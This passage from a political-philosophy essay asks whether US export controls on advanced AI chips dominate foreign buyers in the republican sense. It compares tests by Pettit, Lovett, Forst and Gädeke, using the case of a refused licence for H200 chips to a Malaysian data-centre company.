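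The main objection is that people will disagree about which rejections are reasonable. An American official may think that national security settles the matter, while a Malaysian manager thinks it counts for very little. Pettit wants to avoid such disputes, and argues that with a moral definition of arbitrariness, people can agree about who is dominated only if they already share a moral outlook. Forst can reply that the people concerned, rather than the theorist, have to judge the reasons by testing them in a real exchange. Anyone can check whether such an exchange exists, so the demand for standing is much less open to dispute than the demand for good reasons. Requiring standing also prevents officials from passing the test by publishing an excellent explanation that nobody has a chance to answer.

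### The tests and the refused licence

The table applies the tests to the refusal of the 1,000 chips. None of these theorists designed a test for export licences, so the facts and reforms in it are applications of their ideas.

| Test | What it asks | Facts that would satisfy it | Reform that would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests (Pettit 1997) | Does something force BIS to track the interests of those under the power, as they judge them? | BIS would face a real penalty, or a reversal, if it ignored interests that Malaysians share with others under the rules | A duty to consult people abroad and weigh their interests, with an outside body to enforce it |
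| Control (Pettit 2010 and 2012) | Do those under the power share equally in controlling it, and can they together call it off? | Malaysians could challenge the refusal and had an equal part in setting the criteria, which they and others could change | Shared rule-making, plus appeals to a body that the United States cannot overrule alone |
| Rules (Lovett 2010) | Do effective rules that everyone concerned knows limit the power? | BIS applied published criteria, and a court would have corrected it if it had not | A clear statute with listed grounds for refusal, deadlines and independent enforcement |
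| Justification (Forst) | Could those under the power reasonably reject the reasons for it, and can they demand reasons? | The company received reasons that would apply equally to an American-owned buyer, and had a chance to answer them | A right to written reasons and a hearing, and no exemptions that depend only on nationality |

The deepest division is between the rules test and the control test. Suppose Congress passes the law about orders below 2,000 chips, and a year later lowers the limit to 500. It follows proper procedure and announces the change well in advance, and the courts enforce the new limit as faithfully as the old one. The Malaysian company can no longer count on approval for its 1,000 chips. There may be nothing arbitrary about this by the rules test, but by the control test the power was arbitrary all along, because Malaysians had no part in making the first law or in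 changing it. Clearer statutes would not give them one.

The philosopher Christopher McCammon calls someone's power "deliberatively isolated" when only their own view of what should happen guides how they use it. A statute ends the isolation of the individual official, who now has to follow a rule that others made. But a group can also be isolated if its members write the rules and the people subject to them have no input. On that account, Americans as a group would still be deciding for Malaysians.

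Congress and the courts are a real outside check on BIS, as a defender of the rules test could point out, and this may be most of what matters to a buyer worried about one hostile official. But they are also parts of the United States. If the United States is the power-holder, a statute looks like self-regulation, which Lovett's 2010 book does not count as an outside check.

### A minimum and a full standard

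The rules test is a sensible minimum standard for chip controls. It is the easiest test to check, because outsiders can compare published rules with what officials do and ask whether existing legal remedies would correct any violations. A single supplier state could also meet it without waiting for a treaty. A power that fails the rules test will also fail the control test, because Pettit's disciplinary control includes the rule of law.

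The full standard should be the control test, in the version that gives people an equal share of control but no veto. The critique of compute oversight rests on the premise that the supplier state can set aside any check that people abroad have on its power. A real share in control would change that, but a statute that the same state can repeal would not.

The other two tests work better as parts of this standard than as rivals to it. To show that BIS is forced to track Malaysians' interests, you have to identify someone who can force it, most obviously the Malaysians themselves or a body in which they have a share. Forst's test helps specify what they should be able to demand when they challenge a refusal. On its own, it could leave them with a hearing and good reasons but no way to change the result. If their standing includes a share in the decision, the test requires much the same thing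 as control.

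## Is refusing to sell chips a form of interference?

A shop that declines to serve you takes nothing from you, and you can still try other shops. If supplier states do no more than this when they withhold chips, they interfere with nobody. The critique of compute oversight then fails at its fourth premise, that licensing chips gives a state the power to interfere in what foreign buyers do with AI. The Malaysian company had no H200 chips before BIS refused the exporter's licence application, so the refusal took none away, and the company could still rent out any computers it already owned.

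Republicans cannot count every refusal as interference, because they would then have to say that any shopkeeper who is free to turn you away has power over you. *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019) argues that markets are a major problem for Pettit if freedom requires that nobody could even possibly interfere with you arbitrarily. Simpson similarly objects that we would then have masters everywhere. In *Freedom in the market* (2006), Pettit accepts that republican freedom constrains property and exchange, but denies that it is hostile to commerce. So republicans need some way to tell harmless refusals from those that count as interference.

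### Offers, options and the pharmacist

Pettit distinguishes removing an option from making an offer you can refuse, which adds an option and leaves the others as they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a neighbour who runs over your bicycle, which removes your option of riding it, or slashes its tyre, which replaces that option with riding it after a repair. A neighbour who merely declines to lend you a bicycle neither removes nor replaces an option you had.

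But Pettit adds that someone who exploits your dependency on a necessity can deny you an option that you were presumed to have. His example in *Republicanism* is a pharmacist who refuses, for no good reason, to sell an urgently needed medicine, or will sell it only at an extortionate price. Patients with a prescription and the money can normally count on getting their medicine, so the refusal leaves this patient worse off than they could normally expect to be, even though the pharmacist has taken nothing they already had.

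Whether a refusal is interference therefore depends on what you compare it with. Kolodny thinks that, apart from invasions of body or property, interference means leaving people with worse choices than they are entitled to. Pettit considers this not very different from his own view, but the difference matters for chips. Until November 2026, a Malaysian company with the money could generally buy such chips without a US licence, so by the standard of what buyers could normally count on, the new rule took an option away. It would be much harder to show that the company was *entitled* to American technology.

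If interference is judged by what people can normally count on, refusals to sell chips would stop being interference once people got used to them. After ten years of licensing, for example, nobody in Malaysia would expect chips to be freely available. Republican theorists can hardly accept that standard, since slaves may never have expected freedom either. A better standard is what the buyer could have had if the state had not intervened.

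### Whose chips are they?

Unlike a shopkeeper who turns away a customer, the government office that refused the sale in the Malaysian case owned no chips, and the exporter wanted to sell. States can withhold chips in several ways, and only one of them is much like the shopkeeper's refusal.

**A state declines to sell its own goods.** The European Union's EuroHPC programme, for instance, pays for computing capacity that European researchers and firms can use. If it turned away a Malaysian company, the company would lose nothing it could have had without EuroHPC's help. The refusal would not be interference unless EuroHPC, like the pharmacist, had somehow become the only source of something people cannot do without.

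An ordinary export ban forbids a state's own firms to make a sale that both sides want. It plainly interferes with the exporter, who faces penalties for going ahead, but whether it also interferes with the buyer is less clear. The best argument that it does not is that Americans are acting as a single seller, having decided together, through their government, not to sell. If the partners in a firm outvoted the one who wanted to take an order, the customer could not call that interference.

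This argument has some force, because a people can reasonably claim a say in what leaves its country. But it treats Nvidia's chips as if they belonged to the nation. The Malaysian company had found a willing seller, and a third party stopped the sale. It seems fair to call this interference with the buyer as well as the seller, though anyone who thinks interference requires an entitlement will disagree.

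**A state forbids foreign firms to sell to third parties.** Suppose a Taiwanese server maker wants to sell the Malaysian company 1,000 chips from a factory in Taiwan. Americans can't be the single seller, since the seller is Taiwanese, but the foreign direct product rule lets BIS stop the sale because the factory used American tools. A defender could say that the United States is only setting terms for the use of its tools, and that the penalty is also just a refusal to sell, since a foreign firm that disobeys would at worst lose access to American goods.

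Pettit's example of an employer who can fire you for your political opinions suggests why this defence fails. An employer who fires you has only stopped buying your labour, but the threat of being fired still changes your option of speaking out. In the same way, the option "sell to Malaysia" becomes "sell to Malaysia and lose your American tools". Refusing to deal with someone is usually harmless, but threatening to refuse in order to steer their dealings with others is a familiar form of control.

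Americans may more readily see export controls as interference when they are subject to them. In 2025 China introduced licensing for foreign-made products that contain even trace quantities of Chinese-origin materials, as part of its rare earth controls. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) treats this as one case of a dominant state turning other countries' dependence into leverage. An American official who agrees would need a reason to describe the chip rule differently.

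**A state attaches conditions to chips that the buyer already has.** If the Malaysian company had received its 1,000 chips, it would own them and have them in its own building. A rule against reselling them or renting them to certain customers would replace options that come with ownership. The digital licence that Sastry and colleagues discuss, which could stop a chip from working once the licence lapsed, would be closer to running over the bicycle.

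The obvious defence of these limits is that buyers consent to them. New buyers can know some of the limits in advance, such as those in the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, and nobody forces them to buy. This is a good defence if the buyer could have turned down the deal and bought comparable chips elsewhere. Otherwise, its agreement is about as weak a defence as the patient's agreement to the pharmacist's price. Consent at the time of sale also does not cover conditions that a state adds after delivery, unless the buyer agreed to accept whatever the state might later decide.

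Some conditions on chip sales have little to do with how the buyer uses the chips. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli 2026) describes the American deals with Gulf governments in May 2025, which bundled chip access with security guarantees, investment commitments and political alignment. Gulf states have money and cheap energy to bargain with, so they may have been able to refuse the offer. A poorer country that had to make foreign policy concessions to get chips would be in a position more like the patient's.

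The case for calling a restriction interference therefore grows stronger as the state moves from withholding its own goods to restricting its own firms, then other countries' firms, and finally the buyer's property. But this ranking doesn't measure how serious a restriction is. A simple refusal to sell could matter far more to a buyer with no other supplier than a petty condition on chips that few buyers need, even though the condition is more clearly interference.

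### The cost of leaving

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry, you can reduce domination either by curbing the master's arbitrary power or by making people less dependent on the master.

Lovett's 2010 book measures dependency by the cost of leaving a relationship. If you could easily get another job as good as the one you have, your boss probably has too little hold over you to dominate you. As Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, explains, leaving does not have to be impossible for you to be dependent. It is enough that the cost would be unreasonably high. The political theorist Pamela Pansardi has questioned whether this is really a separate condition, since one party's power over another may simply consist in controlling resources that the other cannot get elsewhere. That seems a good description of chips, and on either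 view the thing to measure is the same:

exit cost = earnings with US-controlled chips − earnings with the best alternative + cost of switching

Suppose, with invented figures, that the 1,000 H200s would earn the company $30 million over three years. Chinese chips would earn it $18 million, and adapting its software to them would cost $3 million. Leaving would then cost the company $15 million, half of what it hoped to earn. If better Chinese chips could earn it $27 million and adapting the software cost only $1 million, leaving would cost $4 million. A threat of refusal from BIS would then be much less frightening, even if American law were the same.

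*Exit Left* (Taylor, 2017) builds a version of republicanism on the idea that the best protection against arbitrary power is being able to choose among many providers and leave any that treats you badly. Taylor borrows Adam Smith's observation that a tradesman with a thousand customers depends somewhat on all of them but not absolutely on any one. Being able to leave easily also helps those who stay, because people in power listen more carefully to complaints from someone who could leave.

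This applies to chips only if the providers are independent of one another. AMD competes with Nvidia, but both are American firms, so a buyer that BIS has refused gains little by switching between them. Their competition may lower prices without reducing the state's power.

Making exit easier can also hurt the weakest at first. Taylor agrees with the economist Albert Hirschman that when leaving becomes possible but is still hard, the best-placed people go first, and those left behind lose their most effective allies. Wealthy countries that found a way around American controls might similarly stop pressing for fairer rules, leaving small buyers elsewhere with less influence. Taylor's answer is to make exit easy enough for everyone.

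Policy partly determines how hard exit is. Taylor's example is divorce, which is much more useful to an abused wife if there are shelters and she keeps a fair share of the property. Governments can also make exit harder. In May 2025 BIS warned that anyone using certain Huawei AI chips without its permission risked breaking US export rules. A supplier state that withholds its own chips and also discourages people from using its rival's adds to the dependency that gives it power.

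### The alternatives in 2026

The only near-complete alternative is a parallel Chinese supply chain, which Ereli describes as including Huawei's Ascend processors, factories run by the chipmaker SMIC, and Chinese cloud companies. SMIC's production technology is becoming more competitive, but Ereli expects China's independence in the most advanced technology to remain limited for some years. If Winter-Levy's 2024 judgement that China could not meet its own needs still holds, a Malaysian buyer would also be competing with Chinese firms for scarce chips.

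Switching from Nvidia's chips is expensive even when others are available, because programmers have written so much AI software for Nvidia's. The problem is larger for a whole country. García-Herrero and Dutta compare it with dependence on the dollar. A state can rewrite its trade contracts in another currency fairly cheaply, but it would need much longer to replace the models, cloud services and chips that its hospitals, courts and tax offices rely on.

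Renting computing power makes some users less dependent. If the Malaysian company cannot get its chips, a local hospital could rent from a nearby American-owned data centre and might hardly notice the difference. But the provider is often subject to the same government that refused to sell the chips. Using 2024 figures, Ereli puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at well over 60% of the world cloud market.

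Foreign customers who access a model through its developer face a similar risk. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave the American AI developer Anthropic ninety minutes' notice to restrict two of its most capable models to US citizens. García-Herrero and Dutta recount that Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide because it would not put the required controls in place in that time. The models came back on 1 July, but foreign customers had learned how quickly they could lose access.

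Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are safer in this respect. The best of them are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American models, but good enough for much ordinary work. A hospital that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever Washington decides. It still needs chips to run the model, but older ones may be enough. The data-centre company sells computing power, so open-weight models are no substitute for the chips it needs, and if anything they give its customers more reason to buy computing power.

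The degree of domination therefore varies a lot. It is probably slight for a hospital with ordinary needs and several ways to meet them, and greater for the Malaysian company, which could use other chips but would lose money on them. A foreign developer who wants to train a leading model has very few places to get enough chips. Chip factories that rely on American tools may be the most dependent. Better Chinese processors would not help them, because they need other tools.

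The domination of buyers would fade if they could buy comparable chips from a source outside American control, move software easily between the two kinds of chip, and switch without being punished. They would not need a share in BIS's decisions, because BIS would no longer have much power over them. Conditions on chips already delivered would constrain buyers for longer, since they have already paid for the chips and may have to wait years to replace them.

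Even a modest alternative would help. García-Herrero and Dutta argue that a small shared reserve of computing power would let dependent countries keep critical services running during a cut-off and negotiate to regain access. They claim only that this would make dependence reversible, not that it would end it. Moving to Huawei would achieve less than it seems, because a company that could buy only Chinese chips would depend on Beijing instead. The Malaysian company would be safest if it could buy from either side and keep operating if it lost one of them.

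## Whose freedom is at stake, and who dominates whom?

A company's freedom does not matter for its own sake. Pettit accepts Kolodny's view that only individual people ultimately count morally, and assumes that dominating a group matters because of what it does to the people in it. Critics of compute oversight therefore have to say which people lose their freedom. The managers and owners of the Malaysian company are among them, but they are few and have other ways to make a living. The Malaysian public has a stronger complaint, which depends on what American power does to the Malaysian state.

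### How power over a state reaches its citizens

*The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit, 2016) defines a "people" as the population that a state rules and claims to speak for, whether or not its members share a language or culture. Such a people can be unfree in two ways. It may not control its own government, as under a kindly colonial governor who protects the residents from one another but answers to none of them. Or it may control its government while an outside power controls what that government can do.

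Pettit argues that if another state can stop your government from adopting certain laws, you and your fellow citizens don't fully control your government. In his view, the other state shares that control and has power over you through your government.

Suppose Malaysians elect a government that promises an AI tutor for every state school, running on computers inside Malaysia. The ministry needs several thousand advanced chips, so the voters have really chosen a tutor for every school on the condition that BIS agrees. If ministers quietly drop the plan because they expect a refusal, the voters have lost something even though BIS did nothing. Looking only at each person's private options would miss this loss, because no Malaysian could have set up the programme alone.

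Individuals can claim protection only for choices that everyone can make at the same time, and Pettit applies the same limit to peoples. He calls a people's protected choices "sovereign liberties". They exclude interfering with other peoples, except perhaps in retaliation, and adding unilaterally to shared dangers such as climate change or antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Pettit does not mention AI, but training a model that could help someone build a biological weapon seems to add to a shared danger in the same way.

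That concedes a good deal to defenders of chip controls. Malaysia can claim the freedom to run its schools as it likes, but not the freedom to endanger everyone else. The same chips could serve either purpose, so it matters a lot who sets the limits. Pettit wants states to settle the list of sovereign liberties together, probably over a long period of debate and compromise. A state that accepts a limit by joining a treaty is still acting for its citizens, but BIS currently sets the limits for Malaysia by itself.

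Under a rough test Pettit suggests, a people has enough protection if its representatives can talk straight to those of other countries, with nobody forced to sound like a supplicant or entitled to sound like a master. A Malaysian trade minister who thought the November rule unfair but praised it for fear of losing chips would fail to talk straight for the reason Pettit has in mind.

### Which governments can complain?

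Pettit restricts this protection to representative states, those fit to speak for their people because the people have means to control them. An oppressive government, or one too weak to provide basic services, has no claim of its own against outside domination. His reason is practical. Protecting the independence of a brutal government could mean protecting its brutality, and he thinks it would be "madness" to hold that up as an ideal. But he says every people has a claim against outside domination, whatever its government is like.

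The standard is somewhat lower than democracy. Gädeke (2016) explains in *The Domination of States* that, for Pettit, an undemocratic state may still represent its people "indicatively" if it is effective and does not oppress them. Its decisions then give a fair indication of what the people think, as a good sample would, although the people cannot make the government respond to them.

Neither Pettit nor Gädeke sorts chip buyers into these groups, but some cases are fairly clear. Malaysia is probably a representative state, because in 2018 its voters rejected the coalition that had governed since independence, and the coalition left office.

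Indicative representation requires, among other things, that a state not be oppressive, and China very probably fails that requirement. The Communist Party lets no rival compete for national power and imprisons people who organise against it. A defender could say that the government has made most Chinese people much richer and that many support it, but neither point shows that the state is not oppressive.

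The Gulf monarchies are harder to place. They provide good public services, but hereditary rulers hold the power, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates ban political parties. Pettit also counts as a state's citizens the able-minded adults who live there more or less permanently. Foreigners make up most of the population of the Emirates and Qatar, and many stay for years with no prospect of legal citizenship. A ruler could therefore represent Emirati nationals quite well without representing most of the people he rules.

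If Pettit is right, the Malaysian government could complain of American domination but the Chinese government could not. That would help the United States defend its controls on China, their main target. But the November rule also covers Brazil and Indonesia, which both hold competitive national elections and so, on his view, are among the states with the strongest claim to protection.

### The power to start again

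Gädeke thinks Pettit sets the limit in the wrong place. One possible reason for this limit is that a people exists as a group only when it controls its state. A dictatorship would then have a government and many separate individuals, so an outsider who dominated the government would not be dominating a people. Gädeke answers this with the theory of groups that Pettit himself developed with the philosopher Christian List.

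The theory starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three ministers must decide whether to build a national AI data centre, and all agree they should build it if and only if it is both affordable and safe.

| | Affordable? | Safe? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister B | Yes | No | No |
| Minister C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict each other, even though each minister's own answers are consistent. To act sensibly, the cabinet has to notice the contradiction and change one of its answers, and it may then build a data centre that two of the three ministers oppose. List and Pettit infer that a group can have views of its own, although these depend on what its members think.

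Gädeke concludes that whoever dominates a group dominates its members in their capacity as people who reason and act together. An orchestra can choose to play Mahler's Fifth Symphony and a country can choose to have free health care, but no violinist or patient can make these choices alone. So an outsider could control what the members can do together even if all of them had secure private lives.

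It is less obvious that the subjects of a dictator reason and act together. Gädeke points out that, in Pettit's theory, most members of a group can be passive as long as they could protest or leave. Defenders of Pettit's limit can reply that people cannot simply leave the world of states, so they need more control over a state than over a club, and that a dictatorship gives them too little.

Gädeke's main argument works even if this reply is right. People who live under the same institutions could still take them over and remake them. Gädeke calls this ability their constitutive power. Pettit himself describes the population of an unrepresentative state as at least potentially a collective people. An outsider can dominate these people by restricting their constitutive power.

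Gädeke's example is a small country, A, which has a brutal dictator and a much stronger neighbour, B. Young guerrillas overthrow the dictator and set out to build a state that dominates nobody. But B is as strong as before, so they can carry out their plans only as long as B is pleased or indifferent. The people of A still lack the power to make the state fully their own, as they did before the revolution. She thinks the same can happen without soldiers, when a lender such as the International Monetary Fund can demand that a country restructure its institutions in return for a loan it urgently needs. The citizens can protest, but they have no way to control the lender.

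On this view, no state should be dominated, whether or not it represents its people. Gädeke also denies that reducing oppression inside a state could justify outsiders in dominating it. She does allow interference under common institutions that keep it from being arbitrary. If her argument were applied to chips, China would not be entitled to H200s, but whoever refused them would have to answer to some institution in which China also had a place.

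The guerrilla example applies only in part to chips. A neighbour with an army can veto almost anything, whereas BIS can withhold one kind of product, and people can write a constitution without advanced processors. But suppose a Gulf country had moved its hospitals, courts and tax offices onto American chips that needed regular licence renewals, and a popular movement then replaced the monarchy with an elected parliament. The new government would inherit the dependence, and might have to keep the old foreign policy if that were a condition of using the chips. Gädeke's argument is strong in that case, but much weaker against a single refusal of 1,000 chips to a private company, which hardly affects people's power over their institutions.

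Gädeke seems right about who can be dominated. If so, Pettit's limit looks more like a judgement about which governments deserve help. Representativeness still matters when states design a remedy, because ordinary Chinese people might gain very little control if China's government took a seat on a body that reviewed export decisions.

### Domination without a culprit

The political theorists Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni defend a similar ideal of "free states" in a 2016 article, which Ronzoni restates in *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?* (2024). On this view, a country that is formally independent and holds regular elections is still not a republic worth the name if outside pressure moves its most important decisions beyond democratic scrutiny. For example, a government may weaken its labour laws just to keep a multinational company from moving its factories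 abroad.

Ronzoni wants international institutions strong enough to protect states without taking over their powers. Other republicans think this approach relies too heavily on the state. Meine (2021), in *Free states for free citizens!?*, proposes a middle position, in which free political communities can exist at several levels. A regional community might suit chip buyers. Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand all belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and might bargain better together.

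The philosopher Mark Rigstad has a more basic objection to Pettit's theory of relations between peoples. He argues that Pettit treats peoples as more separate than they are and overrates how far a state can secure freedom at home by its own efforts. On Rigstad's reading, Pettit also recognises domination only when identifiable agents impose it, intentionally or negligently, and so has little to say about domination that comes from the structure of the world economy. Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore, in *Domination and Global Political Justice*, also allow that the overlapping actions of many agents can produce domination that no single agent brings about and perhaps nobody intends.

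The Malaysian company could face this kind of domination even if BIS approved its order. Suppose the exporter's bank declines to finance the sale because the rules might change, an insurer declines to cover the shipment, and Nvidia sends its scarce chips to larger customers. Each has an ordinary commercial reason. The company still gets no chips and has nowhere to appeal.

Pettit answers that only agents can dominate, though structures can make it easier for them. He calls living under such structures "structural domination", and accepts that the best way to restrain the agents may be to change the structures. So the dispute is narrower than Rigstad's charge suggests, and concerns cases like the bank and the insurer, where several agents cause the harm and none of them is in charge.

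Pettit's account is enough for the refused licence, because BIS is an identifiable agent that made a decision. The structural account better explains how BIS came to have its power. Malaysia's dependence on American permission grew out of many separate decisions by programmers, chipmakers and toolmakers, and nobody set out to create it. Reforming BIS would leave the dependence in place, and some other government or company could use the same bottlenecks.

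### Supplier states under American power

The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea can each withhold something that chipmakers need, but the United States can also restrict what companies in those four countries sell. The case of the Dutch company ASML shows how the United States developed this power.

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship one of its most advanced lithography machines to a customer in China. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials then looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US rules covered a foreign machine if American parts made up more than a quarter of its value, and ASML's machine was below that threshold. So the officials lobbied the Dutch government instead. When the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited the White House on 18 July 2019, the officials shared an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology.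 Soon afterwards the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence, and the machine stayed in Europe.

On Pettit's account this need not have been domination, because showing an ally evidence is a way of giving reasons, and the Dutch may have found the reasons good. That is harder to say of what came later. In October 2023 the United States dropped the one-quarter threshold for certain older lithography machines bound for advanced Chinese chip factories, so any American content would bring such a machine under US licensing unless the exporting country had put that type of machine on its own control list. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own licensing to two ASML models that the American rule covered, and ASML said it would apply to The Hague for permission instead of Washington.

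The Dutch government recovered formal authority over a Dutch company by adopting a control much like the one Washington had already imposed. Washington could presumably have resumed its own licensing if the Dutch had dropped theirs. Dutch officials had security concerns of their own and might well have chosen the same policy freely, but the republican objection is that they had little chance to show whether they would have chosen it.

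Other supplier states are in weaker positions. When the United States extended its licensing to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not exports from South Korea or Taiwan. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end the standing permissions that let South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their factories in China. It later approved shipments for 2026, but it grants approval one year at a time, so two of the world's largest chipmakers have to keep applying to it.

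These countries have some leverage over the United States because American companies need their products. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from supplying Intel, it would severely damage American chipmaking. But ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate quickly. The Dutch can harm the United States in response to American pressure, which by Pettit's standard makes them less dominated but doesn't free them from domination. Malaysia has a little similar leverage because it assembles and tests many chips for foreign companies, but other countries could take over that work more easily than anyone could replace ASML.

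The United States has also organised many of its partners into a coalition called Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. Its founding declaration is a non-binding political statement. Signatories agree to cooperate on the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and AI models, and to protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern". Japan and South Korea signed at the launch, while the Netherlands and Taiwan took part without signing. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026.

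Qatar's membership suggests that the coalition selects partners more for their usefulness and political alignment than for how well they represent their people. The declaration gives members no vote on American export rules and no tribunal to hear complaints about those rules. A member may get a better hearing from American officials than an outsider, but it still depends on those officials' willingness to listen.

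### Governments, firms and citizens in the buyer states

People in a buyer state may be under the power of both their own government and the United States. Gädeke uses Rainer Forst's term "multiple domination" for this. Forst describes people dominated by illegitimate governments, elites or warlords, and those groups in turn cooperate with more powerful actors abroad and are partly dominated by them.

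The two kinds of power can reinforce each other. Suppose BIS approves a large order for a Gulf ruler's state-owned data centre, on condition that the ruler keeps Chinese companies out. The ruler then depends more on Washington. If the data centre also runs software that monitors dissidents, the ruler's subjects depend more on the ruler. For those subjects, approval could be worse than refusal, even though critics of chip controls usually complain that the controls leave people without chips.

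This can happen in a milder form in a democracy. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship high-performance AI chips of American origin. A Malaysian company that wants to resell its chips abroad may therefore have to satisfy both the Malaysian and American governments. Its owners can vote against the Malaysian government and sue it in Malaysian courts. But if Malaysian officials are strict mainly because they fear losing American supplies, a vote or lawsuit in Malaysia will not hold accountable the American officials whose wishes they are following.

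The company also has power over its customers. A small Malaysian hospital that rents computing power from it, and could not afford to move its records elsewhere, is exposed to sudden price rises or a cut-off. Malaysian law could deal with that by regulating contracts, but it could do much less if the company cut the hospital off to comply with an American rule.

Pettit holds that when citizens control their state, its laws and policies count as theirs. So the better Americans control BIS, the more accurate it is to say that the American people, and not just officials in the Commerce Department, hold power over Malaysians.

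## How freely has the United States changed its chip rules?

US officials would have less power over foreign chip buyers if they needed other governments' consent to change export rules than if they could rewrite the rules in a week. The critique of compute oversight relies on the assumption that the supplier state can set aside any check people abroad have on this power. The changes the United States has made to its chip rules since 2022 are good evidence of whether that is true.

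The table follows two buyers of H200-class chips. One is a data-centre company in Malaysia with no Chinese or American parent company, and the other is a company in China.

| Date | Company in Malaysia | Company in China |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | No licence needed | Licence needed, and BIS presumes refusal |
| January 2025 | BIS plans a licence requirement from May | No change |
| May 2025 | BIS drops the plan | No change |
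| January 2026 | No change | Licence needed, but BIS reviews each case |
| November 2026 | Licence needed | No change |

### A worldwide rule that never took hold

The early controls targeted China. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those restrictions a year later. The stated aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make chips that BIS called "critical for military advantage". From November 2023 Chinese-owned companies in any country needed a licence for such chips, but other buyers in Malaysia did not.

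The AI Diffusion Rule would have reached much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security published it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added a control on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of certain closed AI models. It made an exception for 18 allies, which did not include Malaysia. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

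That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and US partners and allies had objected to it. So foreign objections can carry some weight in Washington, which counts against the idea that foreigners are powerless. But American chip companies had objected too, and the new administration was free to ignore both groups.

BIS took another eighteen months to repeal the Diffusion Rule formally, and meanwhile companies could not easily tell which controls still applied. In May 2026 BIS announced that Chinese-owned companies in places such as Singapore and Malaysia had needed licences all along. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* suggests that some companies had expected the pause to cover more than it did. This uncertainty is a problem even by Lovett's fairly undemanding test, which requires everyone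 concerned to know the rules.

Another reversal came after only six weeks. On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates. In November it suspended the change for a year, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its new rare earth controls (BIS, 2025). China could offer the United States something it badly needed, but Malaysia has much less to offer.

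### H200s for China

On 15 January 2026, exactly a year after publishing the Diffusion Rule, BIS relaxed its policy on the chips at issue in the Malaysian case. It had previously presumed that it would refuse any application to send an H200 to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip falls below a performance limit, is already on sale in the United States, and meets several other conditions. President Trump had announced the decision on social media in December, saying that the United States would take 25% of the proceeds.

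The exporter has to certify, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, that:

- the sale will not delay any existing or new order from an American customer;
- making the chips will not use factory capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States for use there;
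- the buyer will screen its customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must also test a sample of the chips there before they leave.

Most of these conditions protect American customers and the American lead. BIS says its purpose is to maintain the country's "technological superiority", and that it wants to ensure the destination's computing capabilities do not exceed America's. The 50% cap does very little for safety. If Nvidia had shipped 200,000 H200s to American users, it could ask to send 100,000 to China, which is a hundred times the Malaysian order and more than enough to train a dangerous model.

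The conditions also bind exporters much more than they bind BIS. An exporter who meets all of them gets a review but has no right to approval, and BIS calls the policy "discretionary". BIS also kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen than for one in Malaysia. The chips would be equally dangerous in either place, though BIS may have had enforcement reasons for the difference.

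### Ninety minutes for Anthropic

The Commerce Department also used export controls to issue the ninety-minute order that led Anthropic to withdraw two AI models. Foreign customers lost access from 12 June to 1 July 2026 because of a decision they had no part in.

A year earlier, the Commerce Department had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, including its published control on model weights. Washington had not lost interest in controlling models, though, and the department kept enough power to restrict them at very short notice.

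People may want a government to act this quickly in an emergency. If a model turned out to help its users build biological weapons, two months would be too long to wait. A republican can accept that officials must sometimes act before they consult anyone, as long as somebody else can review the decision soon afterwards. But the June order is stronger evidence of discretion than any of the chip rules. Under a licence requirement, buyers at least know in advance what needs permission, whereas Anthropic's customers had no such notice.

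### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule that covers the Malaysian case on 16 November 2026, three days before it took effect. The rule names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and lets the Secretary of Commerce add any other country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. A buyer in Vietnam or Mexico could therefore be in the Malaysian company's position without any new rule-making.

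American-owned buyers are exempt only if the exporter files certain reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

For data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, the rule requires a licence above a limit of 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. By Nvidia's specifications, an H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

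TPP of one H200 ≈ 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

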